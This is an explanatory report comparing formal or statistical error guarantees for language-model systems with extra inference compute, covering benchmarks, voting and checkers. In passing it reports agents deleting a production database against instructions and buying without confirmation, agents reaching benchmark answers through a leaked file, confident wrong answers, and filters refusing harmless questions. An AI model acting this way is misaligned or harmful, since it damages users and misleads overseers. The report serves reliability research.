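# Guarantees against specific classes of AI error, compared with spending more inference compute

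## What it means to guarantee against a class of error

A guarantee against a class of error is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a particular kind of mistake cannot occur in a system's output or occurs at no more than a stated rate. Engineers give such guarantees for flight software and encryption libraries. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly offer models that are right more often than their predecessors, with settings that let them work longer on each answer. Both approaches reduce errors, but users need a guarantee to know which errors they can stop worrying about. A *high-reliability mode*, which is a design goal rather than an existing feature, would guarantee a stated limit on a stated class of error, and would withhold an answer or hand the case to a person when it could not meet that guarantee.

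### Sampling, and what more computation buys

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs. Always choosing the most likely token removes most of that variation, but the answer can still be false. OpenAI warns in its privacy policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*, that the words most likely to come next may not be the most accurate ones.

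*Inference compute* is the computation a system uses to answer, as opposed to train. One way to use more of it is to raise the *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models lists levels from "none" to "max". Before answering, the model generates between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but does not see. A separate "pro" mode does even more work for each answer. The other way is to ask the model the same question several times. A *plurality vote* returns the most frequent answer. Someone who can recognise a correct answer may care more about *sampling coverage*, the chance that at least one of the answers is correct.

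Developers usually judge both techniques by accuracy on a set of test questions. A model's expected accuracy is the average of its probabilities of answering each question correctly. A model with 99% expected accuracy might have a 1% chance of error on every question, or it might always answer 99 out of 100 questions correctly and always get the remaining one wrong. In the first case, if the errors are independent, taking the majority of five answers reduces the error rate to about 1 in 100,000. In the second case, voting doesn't help because all five answers to the remaining question are wrong.

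*Correlated errors* are mistakes that repeat across samples, models or checkers more often than they would by chance. Using several different models does not reliably prevent them. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, warn that all the models in an ensemble may give the same incorrect answer, which creates a false impression of confidence.

Longer reasoning may well let a model answer some of the questions it used to get wrong every time. But a user cannot tell from the average which questions those are, or whether their own is one of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of mean success rates for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. An agent that fails on specific, predictable tasks can have the same mean success rate as one that fails at random, and the rate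 counts a harmless formatting slip the same as a deleted file.

### Error classes

An *error class* is a kind of mistake defined precisely enough that one can decide whether a given output contains it. One example is "a reference to a document that is not in the library catalogue". "Hallucination", as people loosely use the word, is not precise enough.

Some classes of error are much harder to detect than others. Malformed output is easy to detect. If a program expects a date and receives a sentence, a parser can catch the fault in milliseconds without any knowledge of the subject. Detecting wrong arithmetic requires redoing the calculation. Detecting an invented citation requires looking it up in a catalogue complete enough that a missing entry is evidence the source doesn't exist. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a report that Deloitte Australia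 prepared for the government, which contained a fabricated court quotation and nonexistent references that a lookup would have exposed.

An error is much harder to catch when the cited source exists but does not support the statement, because somebody has to read the source. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking. They found that automated systems routinely produce justifications for their verdicts, but the field has no stated criterion for when the evidence entails the justification.

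A forbidden action can be easy to recognise if someone has defined it in terms of observable commands. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the required user confirmation. One line in a log would identify either event, but only after the damage was done, so a useful check has to run before the command is executed.

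Similar classes of error are easy to confuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* described a feature whose citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". That guarantee rules out citations to passages that don't exist, but not citations to real passages that fail to support the claim. By November the sentence no longer appeared on the page, and Anthropic was telling developers who use the feature to extract data to check that each field has a value and a citation, since the service guarantees neither.

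An error can also occur in the process. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and they want definitions of failure to cover policy violations and unauthorised actions as well as wrong results.

### A system that pays invoices

A company might use a language-model system to handle its suppliers' invoices. The system reads each invoice and records the supplier, bank account, line items, total and due date. It compares the record with the purchase order and the company's written spending policy, writes a short explanation for the auditors, and then either tells the bank to pay or passes the invoice to a clerk. The system's errors fall into at least eight classes.

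| Error class | Example | What settles whether it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed record | The due-date field holds "end of month" | A parser |
| Misread field | The invoice shows 1,580 and the record 1,850 | Comparison with the document |
| Wrong arithmetic | Line items and tax do not add up to the recorded total | Recalculation |
| Policy breach | The system approves 12,000 with one signature where the policy requires two | A program, once someone has formalised the rule |
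| Invented clause | The reason cites section 9 of a policy that has eight sections | A lookup |
| Unsupported reason | The reason cites a real clause that does not cover the case | A reader's judgement |
| Forbidden payment | Money goes to an account outside the approved list, or goes out twice | The list and the ledger |
| Payment for nothing | The invoice is in perfect order, but the goods never arrived | Somebody looking in the warehouse |

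In the last case, the system may have handled every document correctly. Reasoning longer about the invoice cannot recover a fact that the invoice does not contain.

### The five parts of a guarantee

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it has a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions under which the claim applies) and documented evidence. For a promise about a language model, it helps to expand these three parts to five by splitting the evidence into a rate and the confidence in that rate, and by adding what the system does when it has to give up.

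1. **The property.** For the invoice system this might be "no payment goes to an account outside the approved supplier list". A formal statement of what a correct output must satisfy is a *specification*. Kekatos and colleagues observe that nobody can verify a system without one, because nobody has yet said what correct would mean.
2. **The inputs covered.** The promise might extend to typed invoices in English from existing suppliers, and not to photographs of handwritten receipts. It also belongs to one exact configuration. When a company changes the model, the prompt, the policy or a tool, Pan and colleagues want it to retest whatever the change affects, since the old evidence may no longer apply.
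3. **The rate or exclusion.** Either the error cannot happen at all, or it happens in at most, say, one invoice in 10,000.
4. **The confidence in that rate.** A measured rate comes from a finite test, and 99 successes in 100 trials are far weaker grounds than 9,900 in 10,000.
5. **The fallback.** When the system cannot meet the promise it needs somewhere to go. *Abstention* means declining to answer or passing the case to a person, and Pan and colleagues count it as successful, reliable behaviour when the system has detected that its own reasoning is incomplete or unsupported.

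Abstaining lowers a system's *yield*, the share of requests for which it delivers an answer at the promised reliability. An invoice system that sends every invoice to the clerk never makes a wrong payment, but it is worthless because its yield is zero.

"99% accurate" covers little of this list. It gives a number for the third part but doesn't define accuracy, so a misspelt street name and a payment to a thief may count as equal errors. The figure was measured on whatever inputs the test set happened to contain, and it leaves out the size of the test and what happens to the other 1%. In ordinary use, users receive those wrong answers with nothing to distinguish them from the correct ones.

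### Where a guarantee can come from

Some errors cannot occur because the system has no way to express them. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a feature of this kind. A developer supplies a schema, which describes the fields an answer must have and their types. Anthropic's software compiles the schema into a grammar that constrains which tokens the model can produce. The output may still break the schema if the model refuses the request or hits its length limit, and a value chosen from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. The grammar can ensure that an invoice total is a number, but not that it matches the total on the invoice.

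Other errors do occur, and a *checker* stops them by rejecting the output. A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects outputs, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A checker is sound for a given class of error if its design guarantees that this rate is zero for that class.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells checkers built on formal logic. *Prove It, Part 1*, published by AWS, illustrates them with a lending chatbot that offers a mortgage with 8% down when company policy requires 20%. One AWS product compares a model's answers with rules written in formal logic and identifies any rule an answer breaks. Another intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and tests it against a written policy before anything runs. AWS contrasts this with statistical claims such as "95% likely to be correct",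 because a proof either exists or does not. This is a vendor's account, and a proof covers only the rules as written. If an employee enters 20% as 2%, the checker will approve offers like the 8% mortgage every time. Most checkers in use, including language models that check other models, are not sound.

Statistics can bound the error even when nobody can write the rule. The developer runs the system on a *calibration set*, labelled examples held out from training, and uses the results to estimate an error rate or to set a threshold below which the system abstains. Rudner and Toner illustrate one such method, conformal prediction, with a weather forecast that gives a range of temperatures and a mathematical guarantee that the day's maximum will fall inside such ranges 95 times in 100. That probability is called *conformal coverage*.

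The statistical guarantee applies across many cases, not to any single one, and it depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that one could shuffle the calibration cases and the future cases together without changing their joint distribution. Rudner and Toner object that this assumption often fails, that the failure is often impossible to detect, and that it occurs in the very applications where people most want to know when a model has been given inputs it can't handle reliably. A fraudster who studies the invoice system and designs documents to fool it deliberately breaks the assumption. A sound check against the approved supplier list still works, regardless of who designed the document. No such check can determine whether the reason written for the auditors is a fair reading of the policy, but a statistical guarantee can at least bound how often it is not.

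### Counting in nines

Engineers often state reliability in "nines". A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99% is two. In general, a failure rate of ε corresponds to −log₁₀ ε nines. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month would have 100 failures a month at two nines and one at four nines.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving systems at Tesla, calls the process of making a system more reliable the "march of nines". VentureBeat quotes him as saying, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." By that rule of thumb, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, although it adds only 0.9 percentage points. Reliability also falls quickly in long workflows. If each of seven steps succeeds 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all seven succeed only about 93% of the time.

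A reliability figure expressed in nines, such as 99.99%, means little unless it specifies the kind of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which specifies both a class of error and a unit of exposure. For a related reason, they exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in an average.

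### What the labs sell

As of early December 2026, no leading lab appeared to sell a general mode with a stated error bound. OpenAI describes its effort levels by their speed, their cost and the work they suit, but gives no error rate for any of them. It advises customers to pay for the second-highest level only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive outputs "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free, and must warn their own users to check factual statements independently. In an undated version of its *Business Terms*, OpenAI also gives no warranty that content will be accurate. It does warrant that its services will conform in all material respects to their documentation, which leaves room for narrow promises about documented features.

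In *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, a commentary from the time of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, Carchidi argues that broader guarantees are absent for commercial reasons: the industry lowered its standards and began to ship products that an earlier generation of engineers would have held back. As evidence, Carchidi cites a test on block-stacking puzzles. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all of them, while o1-preview improved on earlier models but did worse as the puzzles grew. The test doesn't measure how current models perform.

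Whether a system is general or specialized affects what it can guarantee, although Carchidi anticipates this reply and dismisses it as an excuse for the general system's lower standard. Fast Downward can offer a guarantee because every puzzle it receives is written in a formal language that gives "correct plan" an exact meaning. A request for legal advice or a market forecast comes with no such specification, so a lab could not state precisely what it was promising if it promised "no errors" across all requests. It could state a narrower guarantee, such as "no payment outside the approved list", in one line and check it with a program.

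## How reliable current models are when they must be right every time

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. If it succeeds on 98% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but the chance that all ten succeed is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. For 100 tries, that chance is about 13%. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, or sampling coverage, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k.

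Real failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, so treating attempts as independent underestimates how often a model will succeed every time and overestimates how much retrying will help. A model that always solves 98 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other two will succeed ten times in a row on 98% of them, not the 82% expected if attempts were independent, and retrying won't solve the other two.

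### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tests whether models consistently answer questions that most people find easy. The team started from social-media posts that showed models failing at simple things, and sorted the failures into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or reversing a string. They then wrote new questions. Each had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and embarrassing for a model to get wrong, and at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four attempts. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

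The team expanded each question into a family by writing variants that kept its logic but changed the names, clause order or picture layout. It kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and the team dropped the family if fewer than three of them solved it. An audit for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys removed another 115 families. That left 136 families of four prompts each (544 prompts), covering 20 skills. About 58% of the prompts include a picture.

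Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools. From the six answers the team calculated the chance that four of them, drawn at random, would all be correct. A prompt with five correct answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 33% on this measure, because ten of the 15 possible draws include the wrong answer. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four prompts, which is the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. These are the results at the highest reasoning effort tested:

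| Model | One try | Four out of four on one prompt | 16 out of 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 91.8% | 76.4% |
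| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 88.4% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 75.8% | 44.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
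| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The family scores have margins of error of roughly four to eight percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models means little. The gap between single-try and family scores is much larger than that. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind across a family. Yet all 18 models could do nearly all of this at least some of the time, with a 98.5% or higher chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries across a family.

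The failures were concentrated on certain prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of being right at least once in four tries at a prompt was 97.9%, barely above its 97.5% chance of being right all four times. It got about 2% of the prompts wrong nearly every time and almost always got the rest right. If its errors had been independent, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given a family score of about 70%, but the measured score was 92.4%. Assuming independence also overstates the benefit of retrying. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it predicts at least one correct answer in four tries on 99% of prompts, but the measured figure was 83.6%. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries.

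Different models also tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, three drew only 11 wrong answers in total, but 15 of the 18 models failed the other one, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. Asking a second model would have been a poor way to check answers to that prompt.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned the causes, but Gemini 4 Carbon got 72% when it repeated the classification. Some of that share reflects how many of the prompts contain pictures. Still, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures, and additional reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one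 or had a single wrong element. These near misses may be the most worrying errors for a company that feeds scanned invoices to a model, because they are the sort of mistake a clerk would overlook.

The models seldom declined to answer, failing to commit to a definite answer in only 4% of the wrong responses. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right, so the doubt may not be a useful warning. Kelly and colleagues also counted refusals as failures. Safety filters blocked some of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to these harmless questions, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. In a high-reliability mode, a refusal would reduce the yield of answers without violating the guarantee.

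### What the selection of questions does to the scores

The way the team selected prompts makes the failure rates in the table higher than an ordinary user should expect, by an unknown amount. The team kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. When it trimmed each family to four prompts, it dropped the variant that models passed most often, unless the audit had flagged a different one.

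For people, selecting the questions raised scores. Individual volunteers answered 80.3% of the full set of 315 candidate questions correctly, and 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, after the team had removed those that volunteers most often got wrong. The team didn't ask volunteers to repeat questions or try their variants, so there is no human score to compare with the family column. The gap between the models' best and worst cases hardly changed when the team restricted the results to the 86 families whose original question all four volunteers had solved, so hidden difficulty in the questions doesn't seem to explain the models' inconsistency.

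Comparisons between the models are more reliable. Developers released 16 of the 18 after the team had finished collecting questions, so the team could not have chosen questions to catch those 16 in particular. The exam also shows that a leading model fails some simple tasks every time.

### Agents and the twelve metrics

Agents have more opportunities to go wrong because they take many steps, and their actions have consequences. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

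They ran each task five times, and scored the agents on twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** has four metrics: whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, whether they use the same kinds of action, whether they take those actions in the same order, and whether they use similar amounts of time and money.
- **Robustness** has three: how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when its tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when someone rephrases the instructions.
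- **Predictability** has three, all based on the confidence an agent reports after finishing. Calibration asks whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination asks whether successes get higher confidence than failures. The Brier score, based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, combines the two.
- **Safety** has two: the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and how serious the breaches were when it did.

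An agent with success rate p on a task scores (2p − 1)² for ending the same way on repeated runs. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 on this metric, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. An early version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the team corrected it after four readers noticed the error. Some widely read figures, such as the range of 30% to 75% in the team's announcement, predate the correction.

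Most of the agents lost little accuracy when a tool's server timed out or returned an error, but rephrased instructions caused much more trouble for some models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind of breach in the airline tasks.

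Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but they have not consistently improved at identifying which tasks they failed. In the airline tasks, most models' reported confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, a system that abstained on its least confident cases and handed them to a person would have gained almost nothing.

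### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over two years but reliability improved only slightly. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

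Part of this gap arises because the score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and the robustness scores on the dashboard already lie between 0.84 and 0.99. A third of the overall score therefore had little room to rise. The change from 0.69 to 0.87 also looks larger when compared with a perfect score, since it removes more than half of the shortfall.

The team also acknowledges that it tried only one agent design per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety breaches. It found that agents could get the answers to GAIA tasks from a file left within their reach and from copies of the benchmark online, and it closed those routes for the final version. In *New Paper*, the post that announced the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the choice of metrics is partly subjective and that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more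 slowly than accuracy. They don't expect the linear trend in their data, which would reach perfect reliability in three years, to continue, because like Karpathy they expect each additional nine of reliability to be as hard as the last.

A more basic objection is that sufficiently accurate models will also be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. The paper accepts that this holds as accuracy approaches 100%. For high-stakes work without supervision, it puts the required accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%, and it doubts that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. Tests of 26 or 165 tasks are far too small to show whether an agent has reached it.

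In late November 2026 the dashboard still included no model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the claim about slow progress is untested on the current generation. *Humanity's First Exam* gives some evidence that reliability has improved. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that played no part in choosing the questions, had a family score of 54.2%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a family score rises automatically with accuracy, while the Princeton metrics are designed not to, and answering one question is easier than completing a long task. Both findings could be right, since current models may fail much less often on simple questions while agents still give little warning when they fail.

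### Repeatable answers and correct answers

Removing randomness from how a model picks tokens may not make its results consistent. Most systems have a setting called temperature, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and the agents' results still varied between runs.

In September 2025, the AI lab Thinking Machines explained much of this variation. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes the lab's finding that the main cause is the changing load on the server. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers inside the model. The order matters because computers round their results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the lab's work on OpenAI's user forum, gives the example that (0.1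 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which token ranks first, and all the text after it may then be different. In the lab's test, one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, the prompt produced only one, though this made the model slower.

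Determinism makes a system repeatable. Engineers can reproduce a fault to study it, and a company with a short, fixed list of inputs can check each output once and rely on it as long as nothing in the system changes. But repeatable answers can still be wrong. If a deterministic system reads 1,580 on an invoice as 1,850, it will do so on every run, and a plurality vote across those runs will be unanimous for the wrong number.

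A correct answer on one invoice also doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next, which will have a different date and total. *Humanity's First Exam* groups prompts into families of four that differ only in their details. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on just one prompt and answered the other three correctly all six times.

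## What more inference compute removes and what it leaves

A developer can use extra inference compute to have a model reason for longer, to take a plurality vote over many answers, or to have a checker pick one of many answers. Longer reasoning changes the answers the model produces, so it can lead to a correct answer on a question that the model always fails at low effort. Voting and checking only select from the answers produced, so they cannot help when every answer is wrong.

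### Longer reasoning

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a problem with many steps may need more tokens than a short answer contains. Reasoning tokens hold intermediate results that the model can build on or correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training in which models learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

Too little reasoning lowers accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with budgets of 256 to 2,048 reasoning tokens per question. Accuracy rose by more than six points between 256 and 1,024 tokens, because the models often could not finish their reasoning within the smaller budgets. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

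Whether a long chain of reasoning beats a short one depends on the model and the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, sampled eight open models many times on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They split the problems into easier and harder halves, and each model's answers into those with shorter and longer reasoning than its median. The figures are the share of answers that were correct:

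| Model | Easier, short | Easier, long | Harder, short | Harder, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| DAPO-32B | 80% | 54% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| R1-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 47% | 22% | 12% | 6% |

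On the easier problems, all eight models did better when they reasoned briefly. On the harder ones, Qwen3-32B was about twice as accurate with long reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B gained five points, and the rest showed no meaningful gain or did worse. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to training algorithms, some of which are known to bias the length of a model's reasoning. That explanation is tentative, and it doesn't easily account for R1-32B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs but fell into a different group from DeepSeek-R1.

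The table also doesn't show that cutting the reasoning short would have helped. The models determined how long they reasoned, and they tend to reason longer when an attempt is going badly. The team reduced this problem by using only questions that had both short and long attempts, but could not eliminate it.

### Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

More effort can also change how often a model abstains. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models from 2025 on three sets of factual questions, without search or other tools. They raised the effort setting or token budget where a model had one. For the open models that had neither, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know", and counted wrong answers separately from abstentions.

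For most of the models, accuracy did not rise consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. Wrong answers often became more common as reasoning grew longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

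Nearly all of this increase in wrong answers came from questions the models had previously declined. On SimpleQA, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers at higher effort were on questions where it had abstained at lower effort. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers instead fell by 4.4 points, but 93% of the wrong answers that disappeared became abstentions, not correct answers. The effort setting had mostly changed whether the models answered. A developer who tunes a system to abstain at one effort level would therefore have to tune it again at another.

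One of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces shows how this can happen. The model began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and concluded "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They add that the final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort. These percentages are weak support for their explanation, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens at high effort than at low effort.

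In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. This comparison is between two models rather than two effort levels. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also described a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

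### Plurality voting

A plurality vote discards answers that appear only occasionally. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) shows that as the number of votes grows, the result converges exponentially fast to the model's most frequent answer to that question, so the error remains if that answer is wrong.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the other 15% scattered over many different answers. Write v for the 40% and u for the 45%. Score each sample +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is the common wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The vote can only return the correct answer if the total score T is zero or more. For any positive number t, the quantity eᵗᵀ is at least 1 whenever T is zero or more, so the chance of that happening is no greater than the average value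 of eᵗᵀ. With b independent samples, that average is

(v·eᵗ + u·e⁻ᵗ + 1 − u − v)ᵇ.

Setting eᵗ = √(u/v) makes this as small as possible and gives

chance that the vote is correct ≤ (1 − (√u − √v)²)ᵇ.

The expression in the outer brackets is less than 1, so the limit shrinks exponentially as b grows. In the example it is about 0.9985. The decline is slow because the two leading answers are close, but it never stops. A normal approximation gives the actual chances, along with those for a question on which the two answers trade places:

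| Votes | Right 40%, common wrong answer 45% | Right 45%, common wrong answer 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 10 | 43% | 57% |
| 100 | 29% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 96% |
| 5,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The first few votes help even on the losing question, because they eliminate the scattered answers. After that, more votes make the result worse. A developer who saw only the votes could not tell the two questions apart, because one answer gradually pulls ahead in both. On the losing question, sampling coverage passes 99% after ten samples, so the right answer is almost certainly among them, but the vote discards it.

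Li and Long counted how often this happens. They had two models each answer every problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, nine times. A wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, at least one answer was correct but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems. On the remaining failures, roughly a fifth of all problems, none of the nine answers was correct.

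Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the experiment limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which probably made them fail some of the harder problems. With nine votes, a wrong answer can also win by chance when the model gives the correct one slightly more often. The counts therefore don't estimate how often a current model would fail.

Voting still improved the Qwen model's accuracy on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, when it used nine samples instead of one. On GSM8K, stopping once an answer led by three votes, or after nine samples, was as accurate as a fixed vote of 17 and used 21% of the tokens. A developer can also apply voting to individual steps small enough that the correct answer nearly always gets the most votes. But samples can agree on a wrong answer, so Li and Long use labelled examples to bound a voting system's error rate.

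### Sampling until a checker accepts

A checker can pick out a correct answer even when it is in the minority. The potential gain is large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses 10,000 recorded attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of 128 mathematics problems. The model was right on an average of 27% of attempts. Voting raised this to about 43%, where it stayed however many votes were added, while sampling coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 98%. Meta released the model in April 2024, and current models are far stronger, so only the gap between voting and coverage is still of interest.

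As in *Humanity's First Exam*, the failures were concentrated on particular problems. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, so it solved 61% at least once in ten attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96%.

To work out how much of this coverage a checker can recover, Iyengar analyses a system that draws N samples, runs the checker on each and returns one of the accepted answers at random. Let a be the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance that the checker rejects all N samples is (1 − s)ᴺ, so at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. Any accepted answer is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

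chance of returning a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, which no number of samples can exceed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had shown in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that imperfect software tests impose this limit on repeated sampling. The formula goes further by predicting the result for any number of samples, and its full form also covers mixtures of models.

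If a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then the share of answers that are both right and accepted, a, is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The share accepted, s, is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The ceiling is a/s = 0.45/0.5, or 90%.

| Samples | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
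| 2 | 67.5% | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 9.7% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

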